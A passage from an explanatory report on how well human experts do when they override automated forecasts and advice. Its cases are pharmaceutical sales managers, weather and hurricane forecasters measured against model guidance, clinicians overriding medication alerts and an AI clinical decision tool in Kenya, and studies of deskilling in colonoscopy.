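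Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the program had no data on, such as a competitor's plans, which is the usual reason given for letting them adjust forecasts. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. By contrast, the emergency doctors' decisions in *Auditing for Human Expertise* clearly contained information that the risk score lacked. The planners may still have had useful information, but adjustments they made for worse reasons may have hidden its benefit.

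Fildes and colleagues also tested a debiasing procedure, which corrects adjusted forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, and found that it improved them. For example, if a planner's forecasts have been about 8% too high on average, a program can lower her next ones to match. An employer can correct this bias without teaching the planner anything. Feedback is more useful if it can teach her which products to adjust, because a program that shifts all her forecasts in the same way can't choose them for her.

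### A feedback session for 21 managers

Legerstee and Franses provide the most direct field test of feedback on overrides. They studied a large pharmaceutical company whose managers, one in each of 21 countries, forecast monthly sales of individual products. Each manager saw a statistical program's forecast before making the final one, and part of the manager's bonus depended on accuracy. An earlier analysis of about two years of data had found that the managers departed too far from the program's forecasts, usually upwards, and that their forecasts were either no more accurate than the program's or much less accurate.

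In August and September 2007 the managers attended a session at headquarters. They saw statistics on how they adjusted forecasts (process feedback) and on how accurate they had been (performance feedback). They also learned more about how the program worked (task information). Legerstee and Franses compared forecasts from about a year before the session with those from the three months after it. In the table, "relative" FVA is FVA divided by actual sales.

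| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 8,411 | 1,941 |
| Left untouched | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Raised | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Lowered | 42.6% | 44.8% |
| Average size of adjustment, relative to the program's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Adjusted by 25% or more | 23.6% | 24.4% |
| Average FVA (units sold) | −10 | +70 |
| Average relative FVA | −1.8% | −0.2% |
| Hit rate, leaving out ties | 49.6% | 50.8% |

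After the session, the managers still changed more than 98% of the program's forecasts. Only four of the 21 left a larger share untouched than before, and eight changed every forecast both before and after. The 1.6% they left untouched amounts to about 31 forecasts. One manager left 30% of their own forecasts untouched, which would account for about 28 of the 31 if the forecasts were evenly divided among the managers.

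Most of the fall in the average size of adjustments, from 27.5% to 20.2%, seems to come from a small number of extreme adjustments, some of which may have been on products with very low sales. The share of forecasts that managers at least doubled fell from 2.6% to 1.6%, and the standard deviation of relative adjustments fell from 270% to 40%, but adjustments of 25% or more were about as common after the session as before.

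The direction of the adjustments changed more clearly. The average adjustment was about as large after the session as before (937 and 940 units), but the average net increase fell from 212 units to 44. Increases therefore made up about 61% of the units that managers added or removed before the session and 52% afterwards. Since increases are the adjustments that tend to fail, this shift could have improved accuracy by itself.

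Accuracy improved, but not by enough to rule out chance. Average FVA rose from −10 to +70 units (one-sided p = 0.066). A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that feedback did harm, would give a p-value of about 0.13. Assuming the forecasts are independent, the average FVA after the session could be anywhere from about −22 to 162 units, so the managers may not have been beating the program even then. Relative FVA, which gives small products the same weight as large ones, did not change significantly (p = 0.289).

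The hit rate is the most important figure for judging what the managers learned. It rose by 1.2 percentage points, about as much as chance alone would produce. Even a clear rise wouldn't have proved that their judgment improved, because smaller adjustments can also raise a hit rate. The managers kept overriding, whereas Reviewer A in the 1,000-case example mostly stopped. There is also no sign that the managers became much better at choosing when to override, as Reviewer B did. They seem mainly to have become less optimistic.

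Legerstee and Franses see some evidence of better choices in a regression relating changes in the 21 managers' behaviour to changes in their relative accuracy. The more managers reduced the average size of their adjustments, the more their relative accuracy improved (p = 0.001). For a given change in average size, those whose adjustments became more varied also improved more (p = 0.024). Bringing the numbers of increases and decreases closer to equal seemed to help too, but this result was weaker (p = 0.145). Legerstee and Franses interpret the result for variation as a sign that managers had become better at identifying when and how to adjust. A manager's adjustments will vary more if she makes small changes to most products and a large one where she has a good reason than if she adds 10% to everything.

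That interpretation is reasonable, but the result is fragile. Fifteen of the 21 managers made *less* varied adjustments after the session. The largest increase in any manager's standard deviation was about 8 percentage points, which corresponds to an accuracy gain of only 0.4% of sales in the regression. One manager's standard deviation fell by more than 900 percentage points, and a case that far from the rest can dominate a regression with 21 data points. The result might not hold without that manager.

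The design has other limits, most of which Legerstee and Franses acknowledge. No group of managers went without the session, so some other change that autumn may explain the results. The later forecasts covered only a few months at the end of a year, while the earlier ones covered every season. The managers received three kinds of feedback together, so nobody can tell which mattered. The follow-up lasted only three months, because another company bought the firm in 2008 and many of the managers left. Legerstee and Franses conclude that feedback made the forecasts more accurate. The data fit that conclusion, but they fit a modest, general correction better than the idea that managers had learned where their judgment beat the program's.

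Feedback can also lead forecasters to adjust more. In one of the 2009 surveys, on financial and economic forecasts bought from outside, people who received feedback on the forecasts' accuracy adjusted them more often. Feedback had the same effect on the participants given a rule about honours students.

### Weather forecasters and their guidance

The US National Weather Service has kept something close to an override record since 1966. Dallavalle and Dagostaro describe it in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, with results up to 2004. The database holds each local office's forecasts of the daytime high, overnight low and chance of rain for one or more cities in its area. It also holds the observed weather and the *guidance*, the central forecast that the office received for the same place and period. At first staff recorded all this on forms and then copied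 it onto punched cards. From 1983 a program at each office matched forecasts, guidance and observations twice a day and sent them to headquarters within about a week.

Until the early 1970s, the guidance came from forecasters at a national centre. It then came from *model output statistics* (MOS), statistical equations that turn the output of a physics-based weather model into a forecast for a particular place. MOS became standard in 1973.

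Across 80 stations, local forecasters beat the guidance on daytime high temperatures in nearly every season. Their advantage on night-time lows was very small in the warm half of the year and shrank in the cold half. They were usually better at forecasting the chance of rain, as measured by the Brier score, which forecasting tournaments also use. But the two-day guidance beat them in the winters of 2002–03 and 2003–04 and in the summer between. The guidance was also improving faster. By 2004, local two-day forecasts were as good as local one-day forecasts had been 20 years earlier, while the guidance had made the same progress in ten years.

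Part of the forecasters' advantage came from which guidance they were scored against. By the 1990s they could consult several models, but the programme scored them against only the one its collection software determined, even if newer or more accurate guidance was available. In 2002 the official guidance switched to a better model, and the errors in its temperature forecasts for two and a half days ahead fell sharply. Before then, a forecaster could have beaten the official guidance just by copying the better one, so FVA depends as much on the forecast chosen for comparison as on the person.

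The programme shows where forecasters added accuracy, but it doesn't test whether seeing their scores helped them add it. Every office took part, so there was no comparison group, and forecasts were improving anyway as the guidance improved.

### Against better guidance

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) examined the choice of comparison directly in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. The centre's forecasters issue national forecasts and can see the output of many models. For rain, the researchers used the *threat score*:

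threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The threat score leaves out the many occasions when a forecaster correctly predicts no heavy rain. Over two decades, forecasters' next-day threat scores for at least an inch of rain were 20% to 40% better than those of two American models. From 2008 to 2012, they were 5% to 15% better than those of the leading European model.

The forecasters' advantage disappeared when Novak and colleagues compared them with a stronger automated forecast, a blend of several models. A program had partly corrected the blend for known biases and adjusted it for local terrain, and it was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline for the next day's forecast. In 2012 the blend and the forecasters did about equally well on rainfall of an inch or more. The forecasters were also no better than the blend on rainfall of three inches or more, where experience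 might be expected to matter most.

Temperature forecasts for several days ahead gave a similar result. Forecasters beat MOS by 4% to 5% even when they issued their forecasts four hours before the MOS figures came out. But the average of many runs of the European model, automatically corrected for bias, was significantly more accurate than the forecasters five to seven days ahead.

The forecasters' large changes to MOS temperatures improved accuracy more than their small ones. Small changes reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of 8°F (4.4°C) or more were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. This resembles the success of large cuts to sales forecasts and suggests that forecasters could tell when MOS was badly wrong.

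However, forecasters' successful overrides may come from another model. A forecaster who sees that the European model is much colder than MOS can follow it and score a large, successful override without any insight of her own. That is still useful, but a program can do the same by combining the two. Novak and colleagues therefore ask for evidence on how large changes compare with the best guidance, including in the most critical weather. They think a person may still do better in unusual situations, because automated corrections work best on errors that recur often.

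### Whether copying wears away skill

The meteorologist Lance Bosart warned in 2003 that copying the guidance could weaken forecasters' judgment, even if the best guidance is as accurate as they are. As Novak and colleagues summarise his argument, forecasters who work with increasing automation may lose the ability to recognise the critical moments when they should depart from the guidance. They would then be unable to help in the cases that justify employing them. Doctors who work with AI raise the same concern.

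Ordinary scores would be slow to reveal such a loss. From 1993 to 2012, the centre's yearly threat scores closely tracked those of the two American models, with correlations of about 0.9. A forecaster who starts from better guidance each year will keep getting better results even if her own skill is fading. Scoring forecasts she makes before seeing the guidance would reveal the decline. The cases that worried Bosart are also rare, so a record limited to them would be short.

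In a more hopeful example from Novak and colleagues, forecasters' advantage over the European model in predicting rain nearly doubled in the five years after they began to receive its forecasts regularly. They may have been learning when to depart from it. Drawing on their own experience at the centre, the researchers credit a policy of starting from the most skilful guidance and encouraging changes only when confidence is high. They recommend giving forecasters their scores soon after each forecast, with the best guidance for comparison, and training them in that guidance's strengths and weaknesses.

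This policy combines deference with selectivity, and the data don't separate their effects. The forecasters may have improved because they made fewer poor changes, because they made better ones, or because the other models they consulted had improved. Nobody compared forecasters who received their scores promptly with others who didn't. Novak and colleagues consider it an open question whether forecasters can learn to beat the best guidance.

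### Forecasters and AI hurricane models

AI weather models have since made that test harder. The US National Hurricane Center began using them in its daily work in 2025. Its yearly *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compares the official forecasts with those of several models for the same storms and times. One of these models is Google DeepMind's, which learns from past weather instead of solving physical equations. The table gives the FVA of the official forecasts relative to DeepMind's model, so a positive number means the forecasters were more accurate.

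| Hours ahead | Position, Atlantic (nautical miles) | Position, eastern Pacific (nautical miles) | Wind speed, Atlantic (knots) | Wind speed, eastern Pacific (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −4.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| 48 | −7.8 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 72 | −14.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| 120 | +4.6 | −24.6 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

The forecasters were mostly less accurate on where a storm would go and equally or more accurate on how strong it would be. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, for instance, they missed a storm's position by 81.4 nautical miles on average, compared with 66.5 for DeepMind's model. The 120-hour figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to share errors, so those counts overstate the evidence.

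The forecasters could often see DeepMind's forecasts, and they may have given them some weight, but not enough. At 72 hours their errors fell between those of DeepMind's model and those of their own best-known blend of models, which missed by 87.4 nautical miles in the Atlantic. Their caution was reasonable then, because the model had no track record in daily use and some AI forecasts did not reliably arrive in time. The season's scores justify relying more on DeepMind's model for a storm's path, but the forecasters had only part of that record while the storms were happening.

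Even after a full season of scores, forecasters still trailed DeepMind's model on storm position in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September, the model was beating the official five-day position forecasts by as much as 30%. The two were about equal on wind speed. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports a similar result for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October. DeepMind's model predicted the path best, but the official forecast, based on a blend of models, did better on the storm's strength.

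Forecasters seem to add the most during *rapid intensification*, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts predicted more of these events than the models available at the time and had a better threat score, which takes false alarms into account. When rapid intensification was happening or forecast in the Atlantic, the official forecasts also had smaller errors at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, some models and blends did better beyond 36 hours. DeepMind's model entered daily use only in 2025, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether forecasters can improve on it in such cases.

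A pattern like this could help a forecaster decide where to depart from a model. She could stay close to DeepMind's predicted path and focus on wind speed, especially when conditions favour sudden strengthening.

### Accuracy and steadiness

Part of the forecasters' deficit on storm paths may be deliberate. The Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours, and a model's predicted path can swing back and forth from one forecast to the next. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a city need to know whether a shift is real. Forecasters therefore tend to move the official path gradually, and according to Local 10 the centre knows that this makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate. From 2023 to 2025, its four- and five-day forecasts changed less between issues than those of the main models and blends that Cangialosi and colleagues compared.

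When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts were much more accurate overall than the official ones, but they varied more from one to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecasts had settled on the right track sooner. FVA doesn't measure steadiness. Managers who judged forecasters by FVA alone would encourage them to copy every swing of the most accurate model. A scoreboard should show how much each forecast changed from the last one as well as how far it missed.

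### When developers correct the model first

Forecasters can also add accuracy by correcting a model's known weaknesses. The European weather centre's AI model has badly underestimated the strength of hurricanes, so a forecaster who knew this could improve its wind forecasts by raising them. In August 2026 the centre introduced an automatic correction which, in tests on the 2025 season, cut the error to about a third. A forecaster who keeps raising the corrected forecasts will make them too high. For now the correction applies only to the model's single main forecast, not to the sets of alternative forecasts that professionals prefer, so whether she should raise a forecast depends on which kind she is using.

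Forecasters can also add value by combining models, but programs can take over this work too. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) applied standard statistical corrections to the European AI model and blended it with physics-based models. The blend consistently outperformed the physics-based models alone. A forecaster who beats each model by averaging them in her head may add nothing to such a blend. To improve on it, she needs to know something that none of the models reflects, or recognise an unusual situation in which their usual weights are wrong.

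A single event is a poor guide to when a forecaster's judgment beats a model's. Before a blizzard hit New York in February 2026, one long-running American model had consistently predicted very heavy snow. According to Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026), many forecasters held back from predicting more than a foot, partly because of that model's past performance and partly because no other model predicted as much snow. *How AI Beat the Old Guard* (2026), a blog post about the same storm, draws the opposite lesson, noting that the European AI model showed significant snow days ahead, when the physics-based European model showed no storm. A forecaster could have learned from this storm to trust either kind of model more. And even if the American model deserved more trust that week, discounting it because of its poor record may have been the right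 policy over many storms.

*AICON* (2026) describes an AI weather model that forecasters have been assessing in their daily work since September 2025. They compare its forecasts of selected weather events with those of established models to learn its strengths and limits before it goes into full use. These assessments are partly subjective, and forecasters may remember striking failures better than ordinary successes. But the assessments can help identify which types of weather to score separately, so that forecasters can later see from their records whether they were right to depart from the model in those conditions.

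## Clinicians who override alerts and AI advice

A doctor who overrides a drug warning may never find out whether she was right, whereas weather forecasters who depart from their guidance find out within days. Most patients come to no harm even when the warning was sound, and when a patient does get worse, the illness may be the cause. Researchers therefore usually ask experts to judge the overrides, so what a clinician could learn from her record depends on how good those judgments are.

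### How a medication alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, a program checks the patient's record for problems such as an allergy, a dangerous interaction with another drug, or kidneys too weak to clear the usual dose. If it finds one, it shows a warning before the order goes through, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and don't use AI, but the doctor, like any other reviewer, has to decide whether to follow the warning or her own judgment.

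An override log contains little information. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) describes the alert system in the intensive care units of an American teaching hospital. Doctors could override a warning without explanation or choose from up to six reasons, such as "Patient tolerated before", "Will monitor" and "Inaccurate warning". If they chose a reason, they couldn't add a comment. The log therefore recorded the warning, the order and sometimes a preset reason, but not whether the override was correct.

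Counting overrides takes some care, since a doctor may cancel an order when the warning appears and place it again an hour later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counts an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many doctors had reordered the drug after seeming to accept the warning.

The log also leaves out dangerous orders that triggered no warning, so it records only one kind of mistake by the program, the needless warning. A hospital can work out a hit rate from such a log, but any catch rate would cover only false alarms.

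### How often the overrides are appropriate

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73.3% of the alerts, nearly 340,000 in total, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

The figures behind the average differ greatly between types of alert. The table compares the inpatient figures with those from three other settings. The outpatient figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the primary care figure from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, and the intensive care figures from the study of "Inaccurate warning" overrides.

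| Setting | Type of alert | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatients | Drug allergy | 96.5% |
| Hospital inpatients | Kidney function | 2.2% |
| Outpatients | Kidney function | 29.4% (85 of 289) |
| Primary care | Drug interaction | 68.2% (338 of 496) |
| Intensive care, "Inaccurate warning" only | Drug allergy | 83% (40 of 48) |
| Intensive care, "Inaccurate warning" only | Dose | 70% (21 of 30) |
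| Intensive care, "Inaccurate warning" only | Drug interaction | 0% (0 of 15) |

Suppose that half of a hospital doctor's overrides concern allergies and half concern kidney function, and that she does as well as her colleagues on each. Her overall hit rate will be about 49%. She should keep nearly all her overrides of one type and give up nearly all of the other, but from the overall rate she might conclude that her overrides do neither good nor harm. Scores by type would show her the difference. She can also use them, because she can see the type of every alert before she decides, which wasn't possible with the categories on the card about traffic lights.

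A hospital can't rely on another hospital's scores for its clinicians' overrides. Overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate 2.2% of the time in one place and 29.4% in another, and the figures for drug interactions differ even more. Alert triggers, patients, and the experts' criteria all vary from place to place.

Most doctors also could not build up useful scores of their own. In the outpatient study, 584 prescribers triggered kidney alerts over three years, and 93% of them triggered 20 or fewer, which is too few to tell a good record from a bad one unless the hit rate is very high or very low. A hospital would have to pool its doctors' overrides, show everyone the hit rate for each type of alert, and keep individual records only for the few doctors who see many alerts.

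Override counts are easier to produce than hit rates, but they are a poor substitute. The primary care researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and more than two-thirds were appropriate. In the outpatient study, the 25 heaviest overriders rejected 95% of kidney alerts, compared with 79% for everyone else, but their overrides were right only slightly less often. A manager who used these counts to find clinicians with poor judgment would have wrongly singled out many people.

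### When the experts supply the answers

Whether an override is judged appropriate can depend heavily on the reviewers' rule, as the 15 drug-interaction overrides in intensive care show. Reviewers marked an override inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm in the warning, however rare that harm was. The researchers acknowledge that hardly any interaction warning could count as inaccurate under this rule. Most of the 15 overrides concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The doctors may have thought the risk acceptable because intensive care staff monitor patients' hearts closely. If so, "Inaccurate warning" was the wrong label, but giving the drug may still have been sensible.

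The two reviewers in that study agreed 94% of the time, which shows that they applied the rule consistently but not that the rule was right. They also worked from patients' charts and couldn't ask the doctors for their reasons. They may therefore have marked doctors down for acting on something that wasn't in the chart, as a panel might have done with the screener who knew about the imprisoned father.

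Experts disagree more when the criteria leave more room for judgment. In one evaluation of alerts, reviewers initially agreed on 78% of the alerts, and after resolving their differences they judged 82 of 487 responses (17%) inappropriate. Because they had disagreed on 22% of the alerts, more than the share of responses they judged inappropriate, a clinician's score could depend heavily on how the reviewers resolved their disagreements.

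A simple model shows what such disagreement does to a hit rate. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge a share *e* of overrides, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 78% implies that each is wrong about 13% of the time. If one of them alone supplied the answers, a clinician with a true hit rate of *h* would on average appear to have a hit rate of

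h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e

A clinician who was actually right on 90% of her overrides would score 80%, and one who was right on 60% would score 57%. The gap between them shrinks by a quarter, so it would take more overrides to tell them apart. Discussing the disagreements should reduce this error, but it won't remove mistakes that the reviewers share, such as those caused by an overly strict rule.

A clinician who gets only a score can't tell whether she or the panel was wrong. If she gets the case, the verdict and the reason for it, she can at least object, and her objection may include a fact the panel lacked.

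### Feedback that goes to the software

Hospitals already collect a lot of feedback on overrides, but much of it goes from clinicians to the people who maintain the alerts. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Clinicians there left 623,270 comments while overriding alerts, mostly on matters other than medication warnings. Each night a program gathers the day's comments and picks out those that express irritation, which staff read on the next working day. Clinicians can also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face and write a message, which reaches the team immediately.

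The comments are useful for finding broken alerts. One alert was supposed to warn anaesthetists when a patient was taking a certain kind of antidepressant. Someone had temporarily set it to appear for every adult, to make a screenshot easier to take, and this version went live by mistake. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. Another alert warned that a heart patient hadn't received a beta blocker before surgery. A clinician overrode it, commenting that the patient had already had one. The team found that carvedilol, a common beta blocker, was missing from the program's list. After they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

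*Cranky comments*, a study of the reasons clinicians type when they override alerts, found malfunctions in 26% of active rules in one system.

The clinician who wrote about carvedilol was right to override the alert, and the hospital improved the alert for everyone as a result. But colleagues who had overridden the same faulty alert without comment presumably never learned whether they were right. Rubins and colleagues try to reply to everyone who sends a message through the faces, explaining what they found. So only clinicians who complain get a verdict, which covers a single case and is mainly about the alert.

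Information from doctors can also fail to reach the patient's record. In the intensive care study, doctors were right to override 40 allergy warnings, in 30 cases because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. Yet staff corrected only one of the allergy entries during the patient's stay. The next doctor could therefore get the same false warning and have to work out the answer again.

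Repairing alerts, like updating a model, puts part of an override record out of date. Suppose 60 of a doctor's 100 overrides are right, and 40 of those 60 are of a single broken alert. Once the hospital fixes that alert, she makes only the other 60 overrides, and 20 of them are right. Her hit rate falls from 60% to 33%, though her judgment is the same and her patients are no worse off. A hospital that repairs alerts and scores clinicians should recalculate old records without the alerts it has fixed.

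### What performance reports do for clinicians

None of these alert studies tested what clinicians do after seeing the experts' verdicts on their own overrides. But many trials have tested *audit and feedback*, in which someone measures clinicians' work against a standard and shows them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, most recently issued in 2026, covers 292 randomised studies published up to June 2020. Nearly half concerned prescribing, and most recipients of the feedback were doctors.

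In the 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback on yes/no measures, the median improvement in the desired practice was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from zero to 8.6 points, so about a quarter showed no gain or a loss, consistent with the wider finding that feedback sometimes makes performance worse. The average, weighted by study size and adjusted for multiple outcomes from the same study, was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2).

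Feedback had larger effects when clinicians saw their own results instead of their team's, when the report compared them with top performers or a benchmark, and when a local colleague they knew was involved. Discussion worked better than a written report alone, and an action plan with specific advice also helped. Comparing clinicians with the average of their peers made no clear difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers hadn't expected. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, which may have differed in other ways. Trials that tested designs against each other support comparing clinicians with their peers and giving them reports that help them pick out the most important problems.

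In these trials, the feedback encouraged all clinicians to do more of something already judged desirable, such as prescribing a recommended drug. Feedback on overrides can't simply encourage fewer of them, because some overrides are appropriate. Suppose feedback led the doctors at Nanji and colleagues' hospital to accept 6.2 percentage points more of their alerts, and the overrides they gave up were appropriate as often as other overrides of the same type of alert. For every 1,000 kidney alerts, they would make 62 fewer overrides, of which 61 would have been inappropriate. For every 1,000 allergy alerts, 60 of the 62 avoided overrides would have been appropriate. The same rise in acceptance would help some patients and needlessly deny others a suitable drug. A feedback report on overrides therefore has to specify the type of alert and what to do about it, which fits Cochrane's advice about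 priorities and action plans.

### Scores for leaving the AI's warnings unresolved

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has gone further than these hospitals by showing clinicians how often they left an AI's warnings unresolved. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes at several points during a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice she can ignore. She must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but she doesn't have to follow it.

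*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from late January to mid-April 2025. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze the results. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the AI's final rating of at least one part of the visit was still a red warning.

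For the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many visits in red as those without it, 35% to 40%. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings, thought them generally good, and tried to get clinicians to take notice of them. They told each clinician her own left-in-red rate and which tenth of her colleagues she fell into. Many were surprised by how they compared. Colleagues also coached them, clinical leaders discussed cases in which a warning had helped, and engineers made the tool respond faster. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

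The left-in-red rate resembles an override rate, not a hit rate. The AI both sets the standard and determines whether the clinician has met it. Her rate gets worse when she rightly rejects a red warning and better when she accepts a mistaken one. A high rate may also mean that she never read the warnings.

Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits, and their ratings show how well the AI's colours matched the quality of care. The table gives the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error, by the final colour for that part of the visit. It includes visits with clinicians who couldn't see the colours.

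| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For treatment, leaving a visit in red was a sign of poorer care. For diagnosis, more than half of the visits left in red had no meaningful error. For tests, the colour had no clear connection with quality, so clinicians had no reason to expect that changing tests to clear a warning would improve care. Penda could have made the score more informative by reporting its four parts separately and leaving out tests.

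The campaign seems to have improved patients' care on average. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, differences too small to distinguish from chance. In the main period, they made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But Penda randomised access to the tool, not the personal scores, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from the coaching, the faster software or familiarity with the tool.

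The raters also disagreed often. When two doctors judged whether a visit contained an error, their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, this noise probably made the benefit harder to detect. It would affect a score for one clinician much more if that score were based on a few dozen visits.

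One result suggests that clinicians learned not only to follow the AI's advice but also to avoid problems before it pointed them out. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and remained at 45% to 50% among the others. Some of the drop may have come from clinicians learning to write the notes that the program looks for, and the raters could not rule this out because they saw only the notes. Either way, clinicians were learning to avoid warnings, but they could not learn from the score which warnings to reject.

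The clinicians with the lowest rates went from leaving about 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Zero is ideal only if every red warning is right. The clinicians with the highest rates slipped back late in the study. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest, and a poor ranking may not be the best way to regain it.

### Trial results and the advice clinicians ignored

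A larger test of patients' outcomes followed from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. Adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the AI. The trial introduced no extra incentives to follow the advice, so it doesn't show what personal scores would have added.

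A panel of Kenyan family doctors examined 1,000 of the trial's red warnings. They considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought only 284 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified. Clinicians departed from the advice at least partly in 805 cases, so the panel approved at most about 35% of the departures, even if all 284 justified decisions were among them.

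By the panel's standard, these clinicians overrode the AI badly, but treatment failed in only about 2% of visits overall. If the same decisions were judged by how patients fared over the next two weeks, most would probably count as successes. Neither standard is clearly right, because many poor decisions are followed by short-term recovery and a panel may demand more than a busy clinic can deliver. A clinician shown her results by only one standard could get a very wrong idea of her judgment.

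An earlier version of the tool, which clinicians had to open with a button, gives a rough idea of which advice they rejected. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of these (58%). They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. If they had accepted advice at random, the two rates would have been about equal, so their choices looked worse than random.

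The clinicians rejected harmful advice in 48 cases, a catch rate of 42%. In 362 other cases, they kept to a risky plan although the AI had offered helpful guidance. If we count only these two groups, 12% of their overrides were right. This figure leaves out visits where little was at stake and treats all harms as equal, but it suggests that accepting more advice would have helped these clinicians, even if it meant losing some good overrides.

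The apparent preference for harmful advice may have arisen because clinicians mostly stuck to their first judgment whether the AI was right or wrong, much as the veterinary radiologists did. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that many involved the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "adopt" such advice by carrying on, whereas adopting beneficial advice usually meant changing their plan, perhaps after they had explained it to the patient. Recording first judgments would distinguish clinicians who changed their plan to follow the AI from those who already agreed with it. The safety ratings are also uncertain, since a single evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 cases marked as major safety concerns.

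### Whether working with AI wears away skill

To override an AI well, a clinician must be able to notice problems without its help. The meteorologist Lance Bosart's worry about forecasters who copy their guidance applies to doctors too. The best-known test of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor has to find any adenomas it misses.

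*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If their ability to notice what the AI misses declined by the same proportion, they would catch about a fifth fewer of its misses.

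The study's design can't show that AI caused the drop. The researchers looked back at existing records and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so the season or a change in the patients might explain it. A heavier workload might also explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One or two people are therefore unlikely to account for the result, but a heavier workload could have affected everyone.

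A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
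| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

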